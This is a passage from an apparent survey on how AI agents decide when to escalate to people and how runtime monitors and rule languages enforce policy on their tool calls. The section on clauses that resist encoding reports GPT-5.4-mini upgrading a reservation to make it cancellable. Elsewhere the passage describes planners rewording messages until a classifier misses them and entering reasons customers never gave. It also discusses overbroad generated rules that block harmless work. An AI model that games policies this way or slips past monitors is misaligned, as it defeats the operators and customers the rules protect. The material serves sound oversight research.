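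Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher. The prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy, and defined the model's threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate.

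| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Under the cost-ratio rule, a threshold of 53% suits errors that cost about twice as much as a review, and one of 92% suits errors that cost about twelve times as much. The prompts in this round didn't specify costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent that asks for help far less often. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

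The numbers are rough. One straight line covers all four subjects, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy hint and found which hinted accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method is indirect, because a model might escalate more without the hint for reasons other than a low estimate of its accuracy.

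They then tried to move two of the models to a threshold of 75%, which is appropriate when an error is four times as bad as a review. One change was to state this ratio in the prompt, and another was to let the model reason longer before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the better choice under this ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
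| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs improved Qwen's results by only 1.9 points (the paper prints this gain with a minus sign) and GPT-5-mini's by 11.1. Both models did best with stated costs and longer reasoning, but Qwen still made the more expensive choice in 21% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 13%. The longer-reasoning conditions used 50 scenarios each instead of 250, so those figures are less certain.

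Fine-tuning removed nearly all the remaining errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, including every case about films, which its training had not covered. Without the hint, it chose correctly in only about 84% of cases about hotels and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

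For someone building an external monitor, this result is less impressive than it looks, because one line of code can do the same arithmetic without training. The difficult part is getting a trustworthy probability, which the prompt supplied in this experiment.

### Deciding at every step

A long task gives the monitor many chances to interrupt. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a cheap junior model that can hand over to a stronger senior model partway through its answer. After each step $t$, the monitor has a belief $B_t$, which is the probability that the junior's finished answer will be right given all the signals so far. Each new signal $e_t$, such as the entropy of the latest token, changes the odds:

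$$\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}} \times \frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}$$

Here $f_1(e_t)$ is the frequency of that signal in runs that end with a right answer, and $f_0(e_t)$ is its frequency in runs that end with a wrong one. A belief of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. If the first signal is three times as common in failing runs, the odds drop to 0.5 and the belief to 0.33. If the next is twice as common in successful runs, the odds double to 1 and the belief rises to 0.50. The builder estimates both frequencies from labelled past runs, so high entropy lowers the belief only if it was more common in the failing runs than in the successful ones.

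The simplest version of the rule compares handing over now with letting the junior finish. Handing over costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$, where $\gamma$ is the price of calling the senior, $q$ is the senior's chance of being right and $L$ is the loss from a wrong answer. Finishing costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-B_t)L$, where $T$ is the total number of steps and $\kappa$ is the price of each junior step. The monitor should escalate when

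$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

If the senior is always right and steps carry no penalty, this becomes the cost-ratio rule. In Shaikh's simulation, $q$ is 0.9, $\gamma$ is 0.15, $\kappa$ is 0.002, $L$ is 1 and $T$ is 40. The threshold after the first step is 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828, and it falls to 0.75 at the last step, when no junior steps remain. If a wrong answer costs £40, a call to the senior costs £6 and each junior step costs 8p under these settings.

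Shaikh calls this threshold *myopic* because it leaves out the option of escalating later. Suppose the belief is 0.70 and checking the courier's record once more costs 8p. The check is equally likely to raise the belief to 0.90 or lower it to 0.50. Handing over at once has an expected cost of £6 + 0.1 × £40 = £10, and finishing at once has an expected cost of £12. If the agent checks first, half the time it can finish at an expected cost of £4, and half the time it hands over for £10, so the average is £7.08 including the check. The check doesn't change the expected belief, so the saving comes entirely from being able to act differently on the two results.

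To find the best threshold for each step, Shaikh starts at the last one, where the only choices are to hand over or answer, and works backwards. At each earlier step, the expected loss for a given belief is the smaller of two amounts: the loss from handing over now, and the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss from there. In the simulation, the thresholds were very low until the final step, rising from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumping to 0.75. They stayed low because gathering more evidence added so little loss that there was little reason to hand over early.

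The myopic rule started from a belief of 0.60, well below its first threshold, and handed over 62% of cases after a single token. It reached 93.4% accuracy using 0.129 units of compute per case, while the optimal schedule reached 96.0% using 0.111. A constant threshold, tuned by trial, reached 95.8% with the same compute as the optimal schedule, so in this simulation it provided nearly all of the benefit.

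Waiting is less worthwhile when each step carries a larger penalty. With $\kappa$ ten times higher, the best policy for the first 20 steps was to hand over almost regardless of the belief.

Waiting is also risky because an agent's next step may be a payment. Shaikh's model leaves out this risk, and its steps are only pieces of an answer that nobody has acted on yet. A threshold of 0.05 is reasonable while the refund agent is only looking things up, but the refund call itself should count as the last step, with a threshold of 0.75.

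### Repeated evidence and confident errors

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the signals are independent once the outcome is known. Signals from agents often break this condition. If one broken connection causes three error messages, and each message halves the odds, the monitor divides the odds by eight for a single piece of evidence. Counting the same evidence repeatedly moves the belief too far towards 0 or 1.

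Shaikh tested a mild case, in which neighbouring signals had a correlation of 0.6 but the monitor treated them as independent. The total penalty, including errors, rose from 0.153 to 0.158, still below the 0.166 for a tuned rule that reacted to single signals. A builder can also avoid the multiplication by fitting a model that predicts success directly from running averages of the signals.

Confident errors did more damage. When Shaikh made 30% of failing runs produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An operator who watched only the number of interrupts might have mistaken the drop in escalations for an improvement.

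The same paper shows that, at the myopic threshold, the extra cost per decision is at most $L$ times the average gap between the monitor's belief and the best belief the signals could support. With £40 at stake and an average gap of 0.10, the extra cost is at most £4 per decision. Shaikh concludes that builders should improve calibration before refining the decision rule. This seems right, provided the signal also ranks good runs above bad ones.

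### A small test on code models

Shaikh tested the idea on 257 short programming problems with two old, small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the junior and the 7B version as the senior. The junior solved 62.3% of the problems and the senior 80.9%. The monitor computed its belief with a logistic regression on running averages of three token-probability signals and escalated when this belief fell below a constant threshold.

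Shaikh had published three predictions before running the test. The first, that escalating during generation would beat waiting for the complete answer given equal compute, held. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor escalated 37% of problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer. The two models together solved 74.7% and generated 0.98 times as many tokens as the junior alone. Waiting for complete answers took 1.41 times as many tokens to reach 75.0%. The second prediction, that the belief would separate successes from failures better as the answer grew, also held, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76.

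The third prediction was that the advantage over other methods would shrink as calibration got worse. Shaikh did not test this on the real models.

The saving in tokens overstates the saving in money, because the count treats tokens from the 7B and 1.5B models as equally expensive. Shaikh also tested thresholds on the same 257 problems used for the results, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. Because the junior attempted each problem only once, the belief may have reflected the difficulty of the problem rather than the quality of the run, a confusion that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in other predictors. This matters less here than for a retry, since a stronger model can solve some of the hard problems.

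The senior solved only 54 of the junior's 97 failures, or 56%, well below its overall success rate of 81%. So $q$ in the formula should be the senior's success rate on cases where the belief is similarly low. A builder who used the overall rate would set the threshold too high and pay for many calls in which the senior also fails.

### Tuning the limit on held-out cases

A builder can also choose a limit without the formula, by trying several on past cases with known outcomes and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. In the 100 steps that the shop checked by hand, 15 of the 60 rated 0.9 were wrong, as were 16 of the 40 rated 0.6. With no interrupts, those 31 errors cost £1,240. A limit of 0.8 sends 40 steps to review for £400 and lets through 15 errors for £600, a total of £1,000. Reviewing all 100 steps also costs £1,000, because steps rated 0.9 were right 75% of the time, which is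 the break-even point. This method accounts for the miscalibration because it calculates costs from actual outcomes instead of the stated ratings.

The cases used to choose the limit should be separate from those used to build the signal and those used for the final test. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Performance Predictors*, where a language model judged whether posts and videos broke a content-moderation policy. They trained a second, simpler model to predict whether each judgement was correct. Its inputs were the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and flags for cases it had marked as inconclusive. They held out 20% of the training data, tried limits from 0.35 to 0.70 on it, and applied the one with the lowest cost unchanged to the test set.

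The best limit was consistently near 0.5. This is surprising because the team put the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error, and the cost-ratio rule then gives a limit of 0.36. One likely reason is that the team balanced the training data by removing many correct judgements, so a score of 0.5 may not mean a 50% chance that a judgement is right.

The study's cost formula also appears to have a fault. It adds the full cost of an error for each one missed and subtracts that cost for each one caught, which counts every caught error twice. Minimising the printed formula with a calibrated score would put the limit at 0.68. The dollar figures have the same problem. On a test set of 150 errors, trusting the model every time cost $127, or about $0.85 per error, which makes a review about $0.54. With GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the tuned system sent 148 cases to review. Those reviews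 alone would cost about $80, but the study reports a total cost of $38.

Measures that do not depend on the formula, such as AUROC, are more trustworthy. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the best single signal had an AUROC of 0.84, and the second model raised it to 0.93. Results on videos were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

Bachar and colleagues also recalculated costs for review-to-error ratios between 0.4 and 0.9, but kept the limit fixed. Over that range the cost-ratio rule would move the limit from 0.60 to 0.10, so a company with different costs should repeat the search. Any company should also repeat it after changing the model, tools or mix of cases.

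### Choosing a success rate instead of a cost

Some builders cannot quantify how bad an error would be but can say how often the system must succeed. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a trigger for this situation based on a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. KnowNo keeps a set of plausible actions, and the robot asks a person whenever the set contains more than one.

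A language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. In advance, the builder collects a few hundred example situations, labels the correct option in each, and records a score equal to one minus the probability the model gave that option. Suppose there are 400 examples and the target is 85% success. In the basic method, the builder sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st. If that score is 0.7, the program forms a set of every option with a probability of at least 0.3 in each new situation. On average, the set contains the correct option in at least 85% of new situations.

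This guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. With a worse model, the sets are larger and the robot asks for help more often. In the kitchen tasks, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L, the main model in the study, and would have needed it in 86% with GPT-3.5.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan. With a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting food on a table succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The experimenters had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary requests.

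Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a very small model, Gemma3-1B, to produce sets with a single action. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95%, this produced questions at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain varied with the target, with rates of 1.0% and 3.7% at 85%, and 13.3% and 14.4% at 96%. Lin and colleagues list other successors, including methods that distinguish ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks and one that combines step-level with whole-run uncertainty in web agents.

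All of these guarantees are averages over many cases, and they hold only if new cases resemble the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly. A household robot that sorts the same kinds of objects every day may come close to meeting these conditions. The refund agent would not, because a fraudster can keep reusing a story that leaves "issue the refund" as the only option in the set, and those cases would no longer resemble the shop's calibration examples.

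## Writing rules that catch protocol violations

A fraudster's rehearsed story may raise the refund agent's confidence, but it cannot change whether the customer has entered the code. A rule that checks for the code uses no probability or threshold. Writing the rule requires an exact statement of the shop's policy, which written policies seldom provide.

Suppose the staff handbook says "Confirm the customer's identity before giving a refund." Before this can run as code, someone has to decide which tool calls count as giving a refund (store credit might), what counts as confirming an identity, whether the confirmed person must be the one who placed the order, and how long a confirmation lasts. An experienced employee settles these points without noticing, but software applies only what the rule's author wrote down.

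### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues designed AgentSpec as a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The shop's identity rule could look like this:

```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    !identity_verified
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger here is a proposed refund that the tool has not yet carried out. A trigger can also be a change of state or the end of the task. Builders can define events for their own field too, such as a self-driving car detecting rain.

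The check is a list of predicates, and the rule fires only if all of them are true. The exclamation mark means "not". Rule writers can easily get this backwards, because the check describes the forbidden situation. Without the exclamation mark, the rule would interrupt only refunds to verified customers. The language has no "or", so to stop refunds to customers who are either unverified or banned, the shop needs two rules or one custom predicate that covers both cases.

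Each predicate has a Python function that takes the user's request and the trajectory and returns true or false. These functions contain most of the policy. The shop's function should find a result from the verification tool, confirm that the customer passed, and compare the order number with the one in the proposed refund.

AgentSpec has four kinds of response:

- `user_inspection` pauses the run until a person allows the action or stops the task.
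- `llm_self_examine` reports the broken rule to the planner, which then proposes a corrective action.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the author chose in advance, such as sending the code.
- `stop` ends the task.

For the refund rule, `stop` would be harsh because it ends the whole conversation when two steps are in the wrong order. `llm_self_examine` instead reports the missing identity check to the planner, which can then run it. If several rules fire at once, AgentSpec's formal definition applies all their responses without ranking them.

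### Tests on code, robots and cars

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote one rule per category. The agent refused many instructions and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged the code in 333 of those cases, or 79%.

In two categories, with 28 and 30 programs, the agent had written code without the requested flaw, so the rules had no flaw to detect. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%, which probably explains the paper's claim of over 90%. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities (code that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its timing), where the rule flagged 3 of 25 programs.

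The team then inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, including every flagged program in four categories. One of these categories was unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding a stored Python object that might contain hostile code. Its rule flagged 24 programs, all of which the team judged harmless. In the case the paper describes, the script only unpacked an object that it had defined itself. The rule recognised a risky operation but didn't test whether the data came from a risky source.

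The second agent controlled a household robot arm in tasks from SafeAgentBench, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out between 0% and 79% of the risky tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules covering 250 tasks, it carried out none. One rule, which covered 96 of those tasks, stops the robot from pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant. The rules also lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

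The third agent, a self-driving system called Apollo, broke no traffic laws in eight test scenarios once the rules were in force. One of these rules intervenes without stopping the car. When another vehicle comes within 10 metres, the rule changes the distances the car keeps when following, yielding and overtaking.

These results show that rules can stop hazards their authors already know about. Wang and colleagues took the driving rules from an earlier study of the same law-breaking scenarios and wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. Neither test shows much about how well rules stop hazards that nobody has described.

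The checks took almost no time. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. These check times exclude waiting for a person or for the planner to reconsider, which can take far longer.

### Rules written by a model

Writing 25 rules by hand is tedious, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, write them. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules. For the coding agent and the robot, it also included a tenth of the risky cases, and the team tested the rules on the rest. The model's rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Other systems derive rules from records of past runs.

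The paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the robot. Precision is normally the share of interrupts that were justified, and recall is the share of hazards that the rules caught. But the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall. The rules missed about 4% of the hazards if that description is correct, and about 29% if the reported recall is. This difference is too large to leave unresolved because the robot handles kettles and candles.

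Some rules were too narrow. A rule meant to protect critical configuration files covered only the files and folders named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. o1's collision rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

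Wang and colleagues attribute much of the overblocking to vague requirements. A current model would probably write better code than o1, but it would still have to guess which results that guideline counts as unsafe. A person should therefore review the rules, and preferably also the sentences they came from.

### A state machine of permitted calls

AgentSpec's rules list what the agent may not do and allow everything else. A state machine can instead expose only the calls that fit the current stage of the task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write its plan as such a machine before it uses any tool. Each state offers certain calls, and a transition can have a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far.

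Their main example is an airline agent that is asked to "Cancel reservation RES123." The simplified policy requires the agent to check that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip, and it allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The planner's first plan is to look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, and cancel if the number is 24 or less or decline otherwise.

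This plan leaves out the check for flown flights. Soteria translates the plan and the policy into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, a program that proves such conditions automatically. Dafny finds a path through the plan that reaches the cancellation without the check. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent acts on the reservation, and the planner tries again with a description of the fault. The same process also tests whether every call meets its tool's input requirements and whether the plan can get stuck.

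In Soteria's strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that its current state offers. He et al. give a trace in which the agent tries to cancel during the stage that checks for flown flights. The software blocks the call and lists the available ones, and the agent then runs the check. In the shop, strict mode would extend the two-state identity machine to the whole procedure, starting with the order lookup. It would also close the store-credit loophole, because the agent could not make a call that appears nowhere in the plan.

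The same strictness blocks harmless requests. If a passenger says "Cancel reservation RES123 and also look up reservation RES456", the agent cannot look up RES456 from the cancellation state, even though reading a record breaks no policy. Soteria also rejects plans that contain loops, so if the shop allows three attempts at entering the code, the plan needs a separate state for each one.

He and colleagues therefore offer a looser mode, which their reported tests appear to use. The planner sees the plan as a list of remaining steps but may depart from it, while a monitor compares each proposed call with formulas about the whole trajectory. The formula for flown flights is

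$$\forall c{:}\,\text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c'{:}\,\text{NoFlown}.\;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

In words, every cancellation $c$ must come after a call $c'$ to the tool that checks for flown flights, and that call must have checked the same reservation number and found none. A sound rule for the shop replaces the cancellation with a refund, the flight check with identity verification, and the reservation with an order.

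Their formula for authentication in an online shop is weaker. It requires the agent to call a tool that looks up a customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before changing an order, but it does not check whether the tool found anyone. A separate formula requires the order to appear in a customer profile that the agent has opened, but neither formula requires that profile to belong to a customer the lookup found.

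### Temporal logic over the trajectory

*Linear temporal logic* is a notation for statements about the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapt it to the trajectories of agents. The formula $G\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, and $F\,\varphi$ means that it holds now or at some later step. The "weak until" operator, $\varphi\,W\,\psi$, means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, and holds throughout if $\psi$ never does. The shop's rule becomes

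$$(\neg\,\text{refund})\; W\; \text{verified}$$

The ordinary "until" operator, $U$, differs only in requiring that $\psi$ eventually happens. With $U$, every conversation without an identity check would violate the rule, even one where the customer only wanted to know the opening hours.

AgentLTL also has ready-made predicates, some of which are easy to misuse. `Called(verify)` is true at every step if the agent called the tool anywhere in the trajectory, so the weak-until rule needs custom predicates that check one step at a time. `Before(verify, refund)` doesn't match the shop's rule either, because it is false if either call never occurs and compares only the first occurrence of each.

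The table applies three versions of the identity rule to four runs. The first version is AgentLTL's `Before`. The other two adapt He and colleagues' formulas for authentication and for flown flights.

| Run | Correct verdict | `Before(verify, refund)` | An earlier verification call | An earlier call, same order, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with no verification | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
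| Customer fails the check, then gets a refund | Violation | No violation | No violation | Violation |
| Customer passes for one order, agent refunds a stranger's order | Violation | No violation | No violation | Violation |
| Customer passes, no refund follows | No violation | Violation, once the run ends | No violation | No violation |

All three versions are reasonable translations of "verify identity before refunding", but only the last gives the right answer every time. AgentLTL can also express that version, using a custom predicate that compares order numbers and results.

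Temporal logic is most useful for longer procedures. It can require the agent to eventually close every file it opens, to follow one call with another within a set number of steps, or to process every item on a list. Elkoussy and Perez's current rule types don't cover clock time, privacy or coordination between agents.

Their benchmark also shows that agents can reach the right answer without following the required procedure. In its artificial tasks, agents chain together arithmetic tools. Without any enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the full order of calls. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models skip steps or batch calls that should run one after another. Skipping or batching steps is a serious fault if each step protects someone. But if the calls don't depend on each other, the required order may have been stricter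 than the task needed. Rule writers can easily make a rule too strict by copying the order of calls from one successful run.

### Conditions before and after each tool call

A third approach attaches the policy to the tools. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract written $\{P\}\;t\;\{Q\}$, a notation computer scientists have used since the 1960s to reason about programs. The *precondition* $P$ must be true before tool $t$ can run, and the *postcondition* $Q$ must be true of the result before the system accepts it.

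ToolGate checks these conditions against a store of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. Facts from a tool's result enter the store only after the result passes the tool's postcondition. In the shop, passing the identity check would add the order number to the store as verified, and the refund tool's precondition would require that verified number. The planner cannot meet this precondition by claiming to have verified the customer, because its claims do not enter the store.

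The precondition also affects which tool the agent selects. Suppose ToolGate's ranking model gives the refund tool a probability of 0.6, the verification tool 0.3 and the order lookup 0.1. If the customer is unverified, ToolGate removes the refund tool and rescales the other probabilities, so verification rises to 0.75 and the lookup to 0.25. The agent is then most likely to verify the customer, without first attempting the forbidden refund.

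On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of realistic tool-use tasks, the contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% through preconditions and 11.8% through postconditions. The largest group of rejections, 8.4% of calls, involved invented values, such as an identifier that did not exist. Another 6.3% returned empty results, and only 4.1% lacked a required earlier step. This suggests that rules that cover only the order of steps will miss many ordinary errors that are just as easy to test for. However, the rejection rate does not measure how many of the rejected calls were actually wrong.

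Each contract covers a single tool, so contracts are easy to read and maintain, but they can use history only if someone has arranged to store it. For example, a rule that a verification expires after ten minutes needs a record of when the verification happened. A rule that every refund must lead to a confirmation email fits the format only if the refund tool also sends the email.

Postconditions have a more dangerous limit. When one fails, ToolGate discards the result, leaves its store unchanged and backtracks. This is safe after a search but not after a refund, because the bank can pay the refund and then return an empty response. The store then has no record of the refund, and the planner may well try again. The shop should record each attempt before it makes the call, and add "no earlier attempt on this order" to the precondition.

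### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only block calls cannot enforce some policies, whatever language its rules are written in. Schneider proved that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce only safety properties, such as "no refund before verification". *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to a monitor that approves or blocks each tool call before it takes effect.

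Ray sets two requirements for such a monitor. It must be *sound*, meaning that no series of proposals leads to a violation, and *transparent*, meaning that it never blocks or alters an action in a run that complies with the policy. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. Ray proves that a monitor can meet both requirements only if the policy is a safety property and the monitor can tell from the actions so far and its predicates whether the run still complies. Conversely, any policy that meets these two conditions is enforceable.

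The shop's identity rule passes this test if the verification tool is reliable. A daily limit on payments to each recipient also passes, although the monitor has to keep a running total for each one. A ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission passes too.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the monitor allows the payment, it cannot reverse it should the confirmation never come, but blocking the payment may spoil a run in which the agent would have sent the confirmation. Elkoussy and Perez face the same problem in AgentLTL, which checks such rules only after the run ends.

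*Edit automata*, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied in 2005, are monitors that can suppress and insert actions. They can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the agent sends the confirmation, then releasing both. This works in theory because the payment is only a symbol in a sequence. But a real agent may need the receipt number from the payment before it can write the confirmation, in which case holding the payment back would prevent the agent from continuing.

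Replacing a proposed call with a different one doesn't make any more policies enforceable, according to Ray, though it may preserve more of the agent's useful work than blocking does. Builders can handle the confirmation rule more simply by combining payment and confirmation in one tool, having the monitor send a standard confirmation after every payment, or setting a deadline.

Soteria partly handles such "eventually" rules. One of its policies requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Before the run starts, Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and at the end it checks the trajectory for anything left undone. A planner in the looser mode may still deviate from the plan and skip the step, and the final check detects this only after the file has changed.

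Irreversible actions also affect where a rule belongs in a procedure. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the agent marks an order as refunded and then proposes the payment, a rule that blocks only the payment leaves a record of a refund the customer never received. The shop should place the identity rule before both steps.

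### When the predicate can be wrong

Ray's first result assumes that every predicate is correct. Suppose the shop also forbids the agent from sending one customer's personal details to another. Code can compare an email address with a list, but recognising personal details in free text usually takes a classifier or a language model. Its score needs a threshold, as a confidence signal does, and it can let a violation through (a *miss*) or stop a harmless message (a *false block*).

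Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages contain someone else's details. At one threshold, the classifier might miss 2 of the 20 and block 49 of the 980 harmless messages. At a stricter threshold, it might miss only 1 but block 147 harmless messages. Ray proves that, for a single decision, each miss rate has a minimum false-block rate that no rule or combination of models using the same information can beat. Once the classifier is making the best use of its input, more complicated logic around it therefore cannot improve the tradeoff, but additional information can, such as which name and address belong to the recipient.

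A single decision is a poor model of an agent because a blocked planner may reword the message and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of five succeeded would be 23%. Real attempts are not independent, but a planner that keeps trying could still find wording that the classifier misses. Ray concludes that scores from recorded runs without a monitor may not predict how the monitor will perform once it starts blocking. The shop would need to test the agent and monitor together.

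Calibrating a classifier on past cases can limit its average rate of missed violations, much as KnowNo does for a robot's choices, provided that new violations resemble the old ones. A weak classifier may be able to meet the limit only by blocking everything. The guarantee does not hold when an attacker can change the text the classifier reads.

### Clauses that resist encoding

The policy document is often the hardest part of this work. He and colleagues used a language model to draft formulas for three benchmarks, then went through each policy clause by clause to correct and complete them. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the online shop and 41 for a mixed set of office and software tasks. They corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. Soteria finished with no violations of these formulas in any test, but several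 of the formulas are less strict than the policy they represent.

One airline clause sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount in both situations, so the agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay. A test case would expose this ordinary programming mistake.

Another mismatch is harder to fix because the necessary fact is missing from the record of tool calls. The online shop allows a customer to cancel an order only if it is "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The formula can check that the agent entered one of these reasons, but not that the customer gave it, so a planner trying to complete the request can enter a reason the customer never gave. Similarly, a robot rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine because the generated code did not account for the kettle's contents.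 In such cases the builder has to add a source for the missing fact, such as a form on which customers select the reason themselves.

An agent can also follow each rule yet defeat its purpose. In one airline run without a monitor, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their cancellation formula accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class, even if it was booked in another class. If the agent looked the reservation up again after the upgrade, the formula would apparently allow the cancellation. The rule's author could close this gap by testing the class originally booked.

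For a vague clause, a builder can sometimes encode a narrower requirement that any acceptable answer must meet. Elkoussy and Perez did this with the idea that an agent should not make things up. Their predicate requires every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. They tested it on 1,917 runs where agents answered questions about software projects. 20.9% of the answers passed, while a language model that read the whole trajectory judged only 6.4% fully supported. An answer can mention only real files and still be wrong about what they contain. A refusal to answer also passes, because it contains nothing to check.

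Other clauses need a decision from whoever owns the policy. "Refund damaged goods if the claim seems reasonable" has no single correct translation. The shop could let the agent refund claims under £50 on orders less than 30 days old if the customer has made no other claim this year, and send the rest to a person. These limits change the policy as well as clarify it, so a programmer should not choose them alone.

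Overly broad rules are easier to find if the builder tests them on harmless cases as well as dangerous ones. SafeAgentBench pairs risky tasks with safe versions, such as pouring water onto a houseplant instead of a laptop. The ban on pouring looks correct when tested only on laptops, but it also stops the agent from watering the plant. The shop can build similar pairs from its own records by taking a refund that the rule should block and changing one detail, such as whether the customer entered the code.

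## Learning rules from past runs and predicting violations

The shop could write its identity rule from the handbook, which describes the forbidden act, but no handbook explains how to tell when a conversation has gone wrong. An agent that looks up the same order four times may be stuck, or the courier may be slow to update the record, and nobody at the shop knows in advance how many lookups are too many. If the shop has kept records of its past runs and knows how each one ended, a program can search them for a rule.

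### Combining weak signs

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor from simple predicates that are unreliable on their own. One predicate might test whether the latest tool call failed, and another whether the agent has made the same call before. Joining them with "and" gives a rule that fires when a repeated call fails. The monitor contains several such rules and fires at a step if any of them is true, a structure known as *OR-of-AND*.

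Their method, LeBet, chooses the rules automatically. For a test on coding agents, a language model proposed types of predicate, and a program varied the numbers in them, such as how many errors must occur within how many steps. Including negations, this produced 5,356 predicates. The monitor could have up to eight rules of up to eight predicates each, so there were too many combinations to try them all. The search therefore starts from a random set of rules and repeatedly adds or removes one predicate or rule. It usually makes the best of the changes it has tried, but sometimes makes a random one to avoid getting stuck.

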